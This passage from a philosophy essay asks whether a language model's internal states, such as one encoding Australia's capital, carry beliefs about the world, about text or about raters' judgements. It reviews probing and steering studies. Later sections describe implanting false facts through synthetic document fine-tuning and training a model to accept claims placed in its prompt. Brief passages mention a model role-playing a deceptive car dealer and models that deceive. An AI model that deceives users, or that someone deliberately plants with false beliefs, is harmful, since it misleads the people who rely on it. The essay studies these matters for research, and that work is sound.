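The definition of a component's function leaves two difficulties. The first is that a state can contribute to a purpose in several ways. S may help the chatbot by carrying information about what people write, by thereby carrying information about the capital, and by thereby making the answers right. All of these are part of its contribution, just as oxygen uptake and richer pasture were both part of the contribution of the antelope's haemoglobin. The second is that a state that has always favoured "Sydney" has never helped anyone get a right answer, so by the definition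 it doesn't have the function of tracking the capital and can't be failing at it. According to the paper, a component malfunctions when it doesn't make its *characteristic* contribution, but for this state we would have to take the characteristic contribution from the states for France and Poland.

### Dependence on users

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's states can have meaning that doesn't depend on outside interpreters. Deployment functions seem unable to provide such meaning, since S would represent nothing if nobody intended to do anything with the model. The account may also be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if functions are to explain how content arises in the first place, they can't themselves depend on states with content. Deployment functions depend on intentions, which are such states. Bigelow and Pargetter similarly worried that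 explaining artefacts' functions by their makers' plans would be circular if plans themselves turned out to depend on functions.

The circle isn't vicious if human intentions get their content in some other way. Evolution and learning could give people's brain states content, and people's purposes could then give content to networks' internal states. A deployment theorist would explain the content of AI states but not how content arises in general.

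Depending on people's purposes is also different from depending on their interpretations. The company decides that the chatbot should answer factual questions, but it doesn't decide what S contributes. Everyone at the company could be wrong about that, just as the Romans didn't understand their concrete. A reader who finds meaning in an ant's trail can't be wrong in this way, because the trail has no content for her to discover.

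The remaining dependence is a drawback for some purposes. A model has deployment functions if people design, deploy *or* use it for something, and their purposes may differ. A shop may deploy a chatbot to sell phones while its customers use it to find out what the phones can do. If both purposes count, a state that favours "this phone has 5G" could succeed by the shop's standard and fail by the customer's. The state's content may also change when a new customer arrives, even though the network has not.

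### One model in different uses

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on text and gives it no further training. A travel firm uses one copy to tell visitors where Australia's parliament sits. A linguist uses another to estimate which city writers will name. A Swamp LLM has the same weights, but nobody uses it. The table assumes that the text-only view is right about pre-training, and extends the other theories from functions to content in the ways described above.

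| Source of function | S in the travel firm's copy | S in the linguist's copy | S in the unused Swamp LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection in training | the likely word | the likely word | nothing |
| Propensity to stay in service | whatever keeps customers | the likely word | nothing settled |
| Contribution to users' goals | the capital | the likely word | nothing, unless it belongs to the same type |
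| What would help (Nanay) | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |
| Maintaining the network itself | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Deployment | the capital | the likely word | nothing |

If the parliament moves to Melbourne and no text has reported it yet, S still favours "Canberra" in every copy. On the selection view, S is correct wherever it has content. On the deployment view, S misrepresents the capital at the travel firm but is correct in the linguist's office, although the two computers perform the same calculation.

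Mossio and colleagues mention a pluralist view, held by Godfrey-Smith and Millikan among others, that historical and present-day functions are complementary concepts. Pluralism works well for the travel firm's practical questions. The firm's managers learn from the deployment function that S is now failing their customers, and from the training history why it does so and that it will keep favouring "Canberra" until someone retrains the model.

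Pluralism is less helpful for deciding whether the model believes what it writes. On the deployment view, S could count as a belief about Australia at the travel firm but not in the linguist's office, so whether the model was being honest could depend on which customer was using it. A change of customer does not seem like something that should alter what the model takes to be true. A change in training more plausibly could, because it can at least alter how the model responds.

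A network's success in use can affect its weights through later training. For example, the travel firm might record which customers arrived at the wrong city, and the developer might train the next version on those records. If a state survives that training because it sent people to the right place, then sending people to the right place becomes its selected function, when before it was only its deployment function.

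## What separates a truth-directed state from other states with content

Even if S has content about Australia's capital, it might not be a belief, because desires, suppositions and lines of fiction also have content about the world. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common way to tell such states apart by what they do. One set of functions marks a state as a belief, and other sets mark states as desires or intentions. For a teleosemanticist, the question is whether the state has the function of matching the facts.

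### Descriptive and directive states

A thermometer and a thermostat dial may both point to 20°C in a room that is at 15°C. Only the thermometer is wrong, because the dial's function is to make the heater warm the room. In Millikan's terms, the thermometer reading is descriptive because its function is to match how things already are, and the dial setting is directive because its function is to bring about what it represents.

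Simple signals such as bee dances often both describe the world and direct behavior. We can test for the descriptive part by asking whether the consumer's success depends on the signal already matching the facts. A bee dance passes, because the bees that follow it find food only if the nectar was there before they set off.

A supposition isn't truth-directed, because the later layers can use it successfully even when it doesn't match the facts. If a user writes "Suppose Sydney were the capital; how far would a senator from Sydney travel to parliament?", a state with the content that Sydney is the capital can help the model give the right answer, which is hardly any distance. The model may also need a descriptive state that records what the user asked it to suppose, but that state describes the prompt.

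S might also be directive. If it is near the output, its content could be something like "write 'Canberra'". Such a state can't be false, only unfulfilled. S is more likely to be descriptive if the model also uses it to work out how far parliament is from Sydney, or to warn a traveller who has booked a flight to Melbourne to see parliament. These answers needn't contain the word "Canberra", but each depends on which city is the capital.

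### Whether a model's answers are supposed to be true

The same distinction applies to what a model writes. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have descriptive functions. They hold that the outputs of a purely pre-trained model lack these functions, but that those of a model fine-tuned for correctness or "groundedness" may have them.

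Training on correctness and training on groundedness give answers different functions. An answer is grounded if the sources it relies on support it. If the source is an atlas that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is a grounded answer and "Canberra", though correct, is not. Training on groundedness alone therefore gives answers the function of matching the source, which makes them descriptions of a document.

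Murray Shanahan argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that when we ask a model a question, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, even if the model has been fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. A fine-tuned model still gives each token a probability, but feedback on correctness can give its answers another function.

The function also depends on what the user asked for. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that chatbots write fiction, play games and quote people as well as answer questions, and that a false sentence worries us less if the user asked for a story. Raters who reward a good story don't penalise its falsehoods. So if training gives a chatbot's outputs a descriptive function, answers to factual questions have that function, but not everything the chatbot writes does.

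Butlin and Viebahn deny that even models tuned for correctness make assertions, because an asserter must also be open to sanction. Their example, as Williams and Bayne report it, is a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its reliability and it adjusts when they complain, but it asserts nothing, because losing credibility isn't bad *for* the thermometer. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also argues that present models don't assert, because they lack a kind of respect for the listener that assertion requires. Both requirements concern a speaker's standing among other people. A thermometer meets neither requirement, but its readings are still supposed to match the temperature. S could therefore be truth-directed in a system that never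 asserts anything.

### True states behind false answers

An output and the state behind it can have different functions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that true beliefs help a model whether it is trying to tell the truth or to deceive. A swindler who wants to send a rival to the wrong city needs a true belief about which city is the right one, even though his statement must be false to serve its purpose.

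Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point against Shanahan's view that a model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet humans track the truth in some domains. Herrmann and Levinstein call this tracking both a means to reproduction and a by-product of selection for it, but tracking the truth can be a selected function only if it is a means.

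In Williams's example, a pre-trained model imitates a writer who knows little geography by starting from the real capital, so tracking the truth would be a means of prediction. Whether the model needs the real capital depends on what kind of mistakes the writer makes. If the writer always names a country's largest city, the model can predict the answer from a list of largest cities and does not need a state that represents the capital.

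Suppose instead that the writer mixes up neighbouring countries, saying that Australia's capital is Wellington and New Zealand's is Canberra. To predict his answer about New Zealand, the model can form S, the state for Australia's capital, and pass it to later layers that swap the two countries. Suppose those layers give 0.9 probability to the city S favours and 0.01 to each of several others. If S favours "Canberra", the loss is 0.11. If S favours "Sydney", the loss is 4.61, and training will correct S. Training rewards a false answer about New Zealand, but the swap produces that answer only if S is right about Australia.

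So if S has world content, it has a truth-directed function here even though the model's output doesn't. But the swap would work just as well if S represented the city that people call Australia's capital. A real model might also not use the swap, and instead rely on word statistics that link "New Zealand" with "Canberra" in texts by confused writers.

### Models that contain many opinions

A model might instead store what each kind of writer would say, without any of these opinions being its own. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn to separate truth from falsehood by grouping writers. Truthful writers share features such as a formal style, so the model can treat them as one character, or persona, and untruthful writers as another. It then infers from the prompt which persona to answer as.

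In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the language model Alpaca on true answers to questions that people often get wrong. On unrelated questions, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, as judged by another model. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Since the training questions didn't contain the facts needed for the test questions, the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had mainly changed which persona the model adopted.

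Joshi and colleagues also trained a small network on equations from invented writers. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they chose one at random to count as true. Some writers usually followed the "true" meaning and others the "false" one. Just before the network answered, probes recovered the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false answer with 79% to 96% accuracy, whichever writer the network was imitating. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation never reached 50% accuracy. They suggest that the network computes both answers and then selects the one that fits the writer.

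Neither answer has a truth-directed function in this network. The researchers could have swapped the labels "true" and "false" without changing any equation in the training data. Each internal answer helped the network only when it matched what a certain group of writers would write.

Writers of real text agree about most things, which may lead a model to give one set of opinions priority. Suppose 1,000 writers each have an opinion about 200 capitals, and each is mistaken about 10. Storing every opinion separately takes 200,000 entries, while storing one shared list plus each writer's mistakes takes 10,200. The shared list then contributes to predictions about every writer, but it does so because it records what most writers agree on, including their shared mistakes.

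Feedback on correctness could turn one of these opinions into something more like a belief. Joshi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may only need to change which answer the model picks, without teaching it a new one. If the feedback depends on the facts, the mechanism that picks the answer succeeds when the state it picks is true, and training can maintain the state for that reason. The states for other personas would remain unchanged and could still be used to write fiction or describe what other people think.

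Role-play makes it hard to tell which states have gained such a function. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone or just follows instructions. Suppose a model plays a car dealer who hides that the brakes are worn. It needs one state for what the dealer says and another for the condition of the brakes, since otherwise it couldn't dodge the right questions. The state about the brakes is descriptive, but in a role-play it only has to match the scenario in the prompt. If the model worked for a real dealer and used real inspection records, a state with the same role would have to match an actual car.

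### Useful mistakes

One objection to truth-directed functions is that selection favours what is useful, and falsehoods can be useful. Suppose one rustle in ten is a snake, and an animal loses 1 unit of energy by running away and 50 by staying near a snake. An animal that stays then loses 5 units per rustle on average, so selection favours animals that run from every rustle, although nine in ten of their alarms are false.

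Calling these alarms false assumes that they mean "snake". Like the vervets' eagle call, the snake alarm helped only when the danger was real, so it still has the function of matching the facts.

The animal may not have made a mistake. In a 2009 article on the evolution of misbelief, Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett argue that selection can favour cautious action without favouring false beliefs. An animal could judge correctly that a snake is unlikely and run anyway, because the harm from being wrong would be so great.

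For a single decision, an exaggerated estimate and a cautious rule have the same effect. Their effects differ when several decisions with different stakes depend on the same estimate. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether language models keep the estimate separate from the rule. In one task, models decided whether to test patients for kidney disease. If missing a case is twice as bad as an unnecessary test, one should test anyone whose chance of having the disease is above a third. The researchers varied how bad each error was and asked for probabilities as well as decisions, with 16 kinds of question in all.

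For the most capable models, a single number per patient, estimated from some of a model's answers, predicted its other answers well. The same was true when models judged who was lying in a party game and forecast the results of social science experiments. We would expect this if the models combined one estimate with a different threshold for each decision. A state that serves many such decisions does best if it is accurate, since an exaggeration that suits one decision will make another worse. But Smolin and Wilder measured only outputs, so the number they inferred may not correspond to any one internal state.

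McKay and Dennett think positive illusions, such as a patient's excessive optimism about recovering, are the best candidates for beliefs that help *because* they are false. Training could produce something similar in a model that gets a reward for solving a problem and loses nothing by trying. A state that overestimates the model's chances may earn reward by making the model persist. This state would not have the function of being accurate.

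Something must make a useful overestimate count as an overestimate. If a 90% estimate belongs to a family of states that usually help by matching the real chances, it gets its content from that family, and it is too high whenever the real chance is 60%. But if the model had used the same state for problems with a 60% chance throughout training, and its later layers had adapted to this, the mapping rule that explained their success would pair the state with 60%, and the state would be accurate. On this kind of theory, a state can therefore be usefully wrong only if the states in its family are usually useful because they are accurate.

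### Criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating a representation in a language model as a belief, each of which can be met to a degree. They are looking for a system that marks sentences as true or false, where the model uses those marks in generating text. S could have the function of matching Australia's capital without any such system, just as a frog's signal can be wrong about a fly even though the frog has no sentences to mark.

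| Criterion | What it requires | Does a truth-directed function require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs | No |
| Coherence | It is consistent across rewordings and logical combinations of sentences | No |
| Uniformity | The model encodes truth in the same way for different subjects | No |
| Use | The model relies on it as one would rely on a belief | Yes, during the history that gave the state its function |

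They require accuracy because they think it is worth attributing beliefs to a model only if true beliefs help explain its success, which is close to the functional test. They consider requiring reasonable beliefs instead, because someone who controls a model's training text could trick it into having terrible ones. They decide against this, partly because reasonableness is harder to test. On the functional account, a tricked model could have states that are supposed to be true but are mostly false. For example, feedback on accuracy might establish a family of states about capitals, and training on a false atlas might then make most of them false.

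Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is a practical requirement. It lets researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answers themselves. A model that encoded truths about cities and truths about numbers in unrelated ways could still have states with the function of being true in both areas.

To test for use, they suggest altering the activations for a claim such as "umbrellas help keep people dry" and checking whether the model then recommends a newspaper in the rain. As with other interventions, a positive result wouldn't show why training kept the state. But researchers can apply the criteria without knowing a model's history.

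Herrmann and Levinstein don't make the ability to misrepresent a separate requirement, because they think any representation of truth can assign a sentence the wrong truth value. But a value is wrong only if the state is supposed to match the facts. Suppose a model has a state that tracks what is true in a realistic novel set in Australia. The state would be coherent, and it would also score well on accuracy because the novelist got nearly all the geography right. But if the novelist puts parliament in Sydney, the state should match the novel, whereas a belief about Australia should still place parliament in Canberra.

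## Experiments that could tell the rival contents apart

An experiment can distinguish the text, judgement and world readings of S only where likely text, opinion and fact differ. It also needs more evidence than a probe can provide. If a probe can read a country's capital from a model's activations, the activations carry some information, but the probe could be detecting only the name "Australia" and supplying "Canberra" from its own training. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly point out that a probe on Othello-GPT could in principle read only the list of moves and work out the board itself, if its training had taught it the rules. Altering the activations can show whether the model uses the information, but only a record of training can show why the state is there.

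### Matching facts or matching word statistics

To find out whether a model relies on a match with the world or with word statistics, Williams proposes altering each match separately. This is possible where the two differ, as they probably do for Australia and Nigeria.

A researcher would choose a layer and measure how its activations for countries relate to its activations for cities. She would shift the activations so that these relations fit the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and record how well the model performs on many texts. Then she would restore the original activations, shift them to fit the pairs of names that occur together most often, and record performance again. If the model relies on a match with real capitals, the first shift should improve performance more than the second in at least one layer. Weakening the match with real capitals should also reduce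 performance more than weakening the match with the most frequent pairs.

Williams would judge performance by the standard the model was trained to meet. For a purely pre-trained model, that standard is prediction; for a preference-tuned one, it includes truthfulness. The choice of standard can determine whether a change counts as better or worse performance. If 80% of the relevant texts name Sydney as Australia's capital, raising the probability of "Canberra" from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the model more truthful but increases its average loss.

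Critics who think preference tuning gives states functions concerning human judgement would want a third condition. The researcher could survey raters, shift the model's activations towards the capitals the raters believe are correct, and score its answers against both the raters' verdicts and the facts. The table, whose last two columns are illustrative, shows how different countries could help tell the rival contents apart.

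| Country | Capital | City most often mentioned with the country | City most raters think is the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |
| Turkey | Ankara | Istanbul | Istanbul |
| Brazil | Brasília | São Paulo | Rio de Janeiro |

The France example doesn't separate the three readings, which are the facts, the raters' beliefs and word statistics. The Brazil example separates all three. The Turkey example separates the facts from the other two, and the Australia example separates word statistics from the other two.

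However, a defender of the text-only view could propose a subtler content than a count of which names occur together. If S instead represents the name that careful writers use, a shift towards the facts is also a shift towards their usage, and would help the model on either reading. A result in favour of the facts in Williams's test would therefore refute only the simplest version of the text-only view. To refute the stronger version, researchers need cases where careful writers are wrong, and they may have to create them.

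### Altering capitals and locations

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, tested their vector for capitals on prompts that gave no hint that capitals mattered. They inserted it while GPT2-Medium processed nonsense prompts such as "table mug free China", each containing a name from a list of 248 countries and territories. On average, the right capital rose from about tenth to third place among the model's predictions for the next word, and it came first in 21.3% of cases.

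The vector had no real effect in 37% of cases. Merullo and colleagues suspect that this is because the model had learned only weak associations for countries that texts rarely mention. Sometimes the model named the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. These failures fit the text-only view, but we would also expect them from a person who had read little about Armenia.

We can't tell from the averages which content the network's internal states have, because the capital is often the city that writers mention most. The results for US states are slightly more informative. The same vector raised state capitals from about 17th to fourth place, and it had no real effect in 20% of cases. In most states the capital isn't the largest city, so the vector seems to do more than promote the largest city. Its effect might still reflect word statistics, since writers describe Albany, not New York City,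 as the capital of New York.

In *More than Correlation* (2023), Chen, Gan and colleagues changed how closely a model's activations matched real geography. Their work built on the probes for locations and dates in Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They trained a probe to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They then used the probe to move the activation for a city's name, in 80 small steps, either towards or away from the city's true coordinates, and had the model name the country the city was in.

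Moving the activation towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away reduced accuracy almost to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already performing about as well as it could. Pushing an activation far from its usual value may also destroy other information, which weakens the evidence from the large drop.

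General damage is a weaker explanation for the result of another of their tests. They moved the activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires and trained a separate classifier to read the country from the model's last layer. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its answer.

Williams identifies two gaps in this work. Chen and colleagues scored the answers against real geography, although the model's training had rewarded only predicting text. They also altered only the match with the real map, so they could not compare it with a match to word statistics. A follow-up could use places whose locations people tend to get wrong. Reno, Nevada, for example, is farther west than San Diego, but many people imagine it is farther east. Researchers could shift the model's internal state for Reno towards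 the city's true position or towards the imagined one, and see which shift improved the model's predictions more.

### Probes for truth

A more general candidate than S is a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones on any subject. The early probes that did worse than chance on negated statements had not found such a direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced this failure to the choice of layer. They trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer on, the probes separated the true sentences from the false ones almost perfectly. But probes from layers 4 to 10 misclassified nearly all sentences with "not". Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds of sentence well.

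We would expect the result in the early layers if they encoded whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of what the sentence claimed about them. The middle layers seem to combine this information with the "not". A state there that tracks the truth of the whole sentence must depend on more than an association between two names, but its content could still be that careful writers would assert the sentence.

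Poulis and colleagues also found that true and false statements separated only in later layers for harder tasks, namely arithmetic and claims about how many of five cities are in Germany. Probes trained on simple facts transferred less well to tasks with more steps. Telling the model to judge whether each statement was correct changed the directions that separated true statements from false ones, and could improve transfer between factual tasks.

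There may be several truth directions rather than one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. It found some directions that work across all the domains and others that work in only one or a few. A direction that also marks what is true in a novel can't simply represent how things are in the world, so a direction specific to empirical claims is a better candidate for world content. The directions specific to one domain also had more influence on the models' output, which makes them better candidates for states the models use.

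Other recent results conflict on how robust the directions are. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the separation between true and false statements weakened after superficial changes to their presentation. It concluded that models classify statements as true or false by how closely they resemble the training data. But a state can have the function of tracking truth and still fail when the wording is unusual, just as a frog's visual system can fail in bad light, so this result does not by itself show that the states have text content.

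*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found better transfer in capable models. Probes trained only on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of statements and on short answers to questions. But according to the paper, such probes probably detect an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief. To separate the two, researchers could train a probe on undisputed statements and then apply it to popular misconceptions. If the probe marked the misconceptions as true, that would be evidence against world content, but even if it marked them as false, the state might still be tracking what well-informed people think.

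### Implanted false facts

Researchers can generate careful writing that is wrong. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that presuppose a false claim. Researchers then train a second model to predict these documents, using the same kind of loss as in pre-training.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter model. For each claim they used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained model applied the false temperature when writing oven software and estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Most of the implanted claims also survived arguments from another model and instructions to reason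 from first principles.

Each reading classifies the state behind these answers differently. On the world reading, the state misrepresents how bakers bake cakes. On the text reading, it correctly predicts the synthetic documents, although it would fail on an ordinary recipe. On the judgement reading, it is wrong about what people believe, since real bakers still think 350°F is right.

We can't tell from the experiment which classification is correct. The fine-tuning rewarded only a match with the false documents, so on the recency view it may have given the state a new function about text. The world reading is more plausible if the state belongs to a family of states that earlier feedback on accuracy had maintained, and if the family's function survived the fine-tuning.

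After the fine-tuning in this experiment, the truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Either a model with false beliefs about the world or one that had learned to expect different text would produce this result.

Slocum and colleagues then searched for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 topics on which they implanted nothing. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

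This pattern suggests that the difference depends on conflict with other text. Nothing in the original data contradicts a false claim about a later event, so its falsehood may not be detectable in the activations. The result would then support the text-only view of this kind of training, at least for isolated facts. But Slocum and colleagues note that their probe may also have relied on the wording of the synthetic documents, which contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Detecting an implanted claim therefore doesn't show that the model disbelieves it.

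Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any claim placed in a special field of its prompt. Each training document followed a claim in this field and agreed with it. They used up to 10,000 false claims, along with some true ones so that the model would not learn to treat the field as a sign of falsehood. They then measured how often the model acted on new false claims without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original model and 0.86 for the model trained on the most claims.

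They also used a method that translates middle-layer activations into words. When the original model processed a false claim, the translation included words such as "false" and "incorrect". In the trained model, these words hardly appeared, and a false claim in the field looked much like a true one.

By these tests, the trained model takes the claim to be true. But its training gives the states that carry the claim the function of matching whatever the field contains. A state representing that cakes bake at 450°F performs this function if the field contains that claim, just as a state about a novel performs its function if it matches the novel. So a state can pass both behavioural and internal tests for belief without having the function of being true.

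In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on a false claim without citing the prompt. They warn that this makes their behavioural measure harder to trust, because they had trained the model to do well on it.

### Twin models with different rewards

Implanting false facts changes the text a model learns from. To test whether feedback gives a state world content or judgement content, researchers could keep the text the same and change only the reward. They would train two copies of one pre-trained model on the same questions, in the same order and with the same algorithm. They would reward one copy for true answers and the other for answers that satisfied judges with a known error, such as thinking that a country's largest city is always its capital.

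Suppose the questions cover 200 countries, 40 of which have a capital that isn't their largest city. The judges' error then affects the rewards for only those 40. The researchers could hold out 20 of the 40 for testing and train the twins on the other 180 countries. If the judges' twin named the largest city for at least 16 of the 20 test countries, it would probably have learned the judges' rule, not just their verdicts on particular countries. A model choosing at random between the capital and the largest city would reach 16 only about 0.6% of the time.

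The twins' answers would probably follow their rewards, so the researchers would also need to examine the twins' internal states. In the judges' twin, the states that used to match capitals might come to match largest cities. They might instead still match capitals while later layers substituted the largest city, or they might survive without affecting these answers. Altering the states would show which had happened.

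The most informative experiment would be to run the counterfactual test by damaging the same state in both twins during training. The researchers could make S favour "Sydney", then continue training and save copies of the weights periodically. If accurate feedback maintains S, the truth-rewarded twin should restore "Canberra", provided some of its attempts still give that answer. The judges' twin should keep "Sydney". If it also restored "Canberra", something other than the judges' approval would be maintaining S, such as a penalty for departing from the original model.

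Two more copies would strengthen the comparison. One could learn from judges who make just as many mistakes, but at random. That copy can't predict the mistakes, so it should end up much like the truth-rewarded twin. The other could keep predicting text in which "Sydney" is the common answer, which would add the text reading to the comparison.

If the truth-rewarded twin's reward came from an answer key, it would still depend on human judgement. A more convincing version would use something an instrument can measure, such as the temperature at a mountain weather station. One twin's reward would come from the thermometer and the other's from judges who consistently underestimate the temperature.

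Some experiments have parts of this design. Joshi and colleagues compared copies of Alpaca trained on true and on false answers, but neither copy learned from judges with a predictable error. Damani and colleagues trained models that differed only in how the reward treated confidence, and both rewards relied on the same answer key. Liang and colleagues compared a model before and after it learned to satisfy users, so the earlier model had no such feedback. All three groups compared the models' outputs and didn't follow an internal state through training.

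### Why the theories would still disagree

Suppose the twin experiment gave the clearest possible result, with one twin repairing S after the damage to match the capital and the other keeping it matched to the judges' verdict. On the recency view, S has world content in the first twin and judgement content in the second. On the origin view, S has the same content in both, because pre-training built S. On a theory based on deployment, the content depends on what people use each twin for, regardless of what training rewarded.

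Defenders of these theories of function could all accept every measurement, as they could with Swamp LLM and its trained counterpart, so no experiment on the networks can show which theory is right.

The same choice arises within Williams's test. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who proposes a similar test, is willing to stipulate the model's task instead of deriving it from training. Two researchers who took the model to have different tasks could alter the same state, get the same outputs, and disagree about whether the change improved the model's performance or damaged it.

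Experiments can still show that a theory doesn't apply in the way its defenders expect. If the damaged S kept favouring "Sydney" under accurate feedback, even when the network sometimes answered "Canberra" and was rewarded for it, the argument that such feedback maintains S for its truth would fail by its own standard.
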